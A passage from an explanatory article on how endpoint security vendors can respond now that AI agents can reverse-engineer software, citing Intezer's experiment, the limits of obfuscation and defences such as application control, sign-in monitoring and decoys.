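Vendors could also try to make their software harder to read. Encryption has given little protection in the cases so far, for the reason Cohen gave in 2024, and an attacker who works out the method once can decrypt every file that uses it.

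Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is harder to follow, for example by adding misleading steps. No single key undoes it, so the analyst has to untangle each part. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* that the security company Intezer recommends both obfuscation and encryption because they "raise the bar" for AI agents.

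In Intezer's own experiment, AI agents used shipped programs and vendors' documentation to rebuild source code for Slack, Apple's Finder and a piece of spyware. The most detailed results were for the spyware, for which the agents wrote about 3,100 lines of code. A comparison tool matched 1,034 functions in the original with functions in the copy and rated the two programs 92.8% similar. Intezer checked separately whether the functions behaved the same way.

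None of the three was a security product, and Intezer did not publish how long the work took or what it cost. According to Zorz's account, it also did not measure how much obfuscation slows the agents down, so the recommendation is plausible but has no figure to support it. The available examples suggest that obfuscation may not help much. The agents identified the third-party components in Slack's code even though it was minified (shortened in a way that also makes it harder to read). Skylight Cyber's researchers found Cylance's scrambled code easy to follow without a language model.

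Obfuscation can also slow down software that has to check files while the user waits, and it makes faults harder for the vendor to trace. It would be most useful if the vendor could easily scramble each version differently, so that an attacker had to repeat part of the work for each one.

The Slack experiment also illustrates a stronger protection, which is to keep the software on the vendor's servers. Slack's server runs on the company's own machines, so the agents had no copy to analyse. They built an imitation by watching how the real program communicated and reading the documentation, and it was good enough to run the rebuilt program. An attacker likewise has no copy of a detector that runs on a vendor's servers and has to train a substitute.

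### What secrecy is still worth

Elze calls the protection that comes from hard-to-read software "temporary friction" and argues that vendors have treated it as permanent. The description seems fair. Friction has some value, since an attacker who needs a week may choose another target or not be ready until after the next update. But its value falls as analysis becomes easier, and customers cannot tell whether an attacker has already done the work.

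Secrecy also hides a vendor's mistakes from people who would report them. The broad exceptions in Cortex XDR were a weakness whether or not anyone had read them, and the company removed them after outsiders decrypted the rules. If it had published the rules, a customer might have objected to the exceptions sooner, but an attacker might also have found them sooner.

Elastic Security Labs' *What's new in Elastic Defend* says the company releases its driver protections "in the open", and Help Net Security reports that they appear alongside the rest of its detection content. Customers can see which driver triggered a rule and why. This shows that a commercial vendor can work without hiding its rules, but drivers are a favourable case because publishing these rules reveals little to attackers. The flawed drivers are already on public lists, and an attacker can't freely alter one, because changing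 a signed file normally invalidates the digital signature that Windows requires.

Attackers can remove a piece of text from their own malware as soon as they learn that a rule looks for it. Such a rule depends heavily on secrecy, and so does a detector that relies on easily changed features, as Cylance's did. Monotonic models with carefully chosen features depend on secrecy much less.

### Defences that don't depend on hidden rules

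Elze advises customers to assume that attackers know what their endpoint product misses, and to strengthen other defences. Application control, for example, allows only approved programs to run, so it can block malware that the endpoint product doesn't recognise. An attacker who knows the policy still has to find an approved program to misuse or get a new one approved.

He also recommends monitoring sign-ins. If someone logs in on one computer and a different computer then uses the same session, an attacker may have stolen the session. This evidence comes from the service that manages the accounts, so malware that evades the endpoint product does not remove it. Customers can also collect the raw records that endpoint products produce even when they raise no alert, and write their own detection rules for them on a separate system. An attacker who has analysed a copy of the product will not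 find those rules in it.

He also suggests planting decoy files and accounts that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, and raising an alert when somebody touches one. Decoys depend on a secret too, since they fail if the attacker knows which ones are fake. But each customer chooses its own decoys and can replace them easily, so studying the vendor's software does not reveal them. The secret key in front of Gmail's classifier has a similar advantage over a hidden design.

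These defences take work to maintain. Application control can block software that employees need, and an attacker might exploit any exception made to allow it. Elze does not report how many of the attacks his company developed would have failed against a customer who followed his advice.
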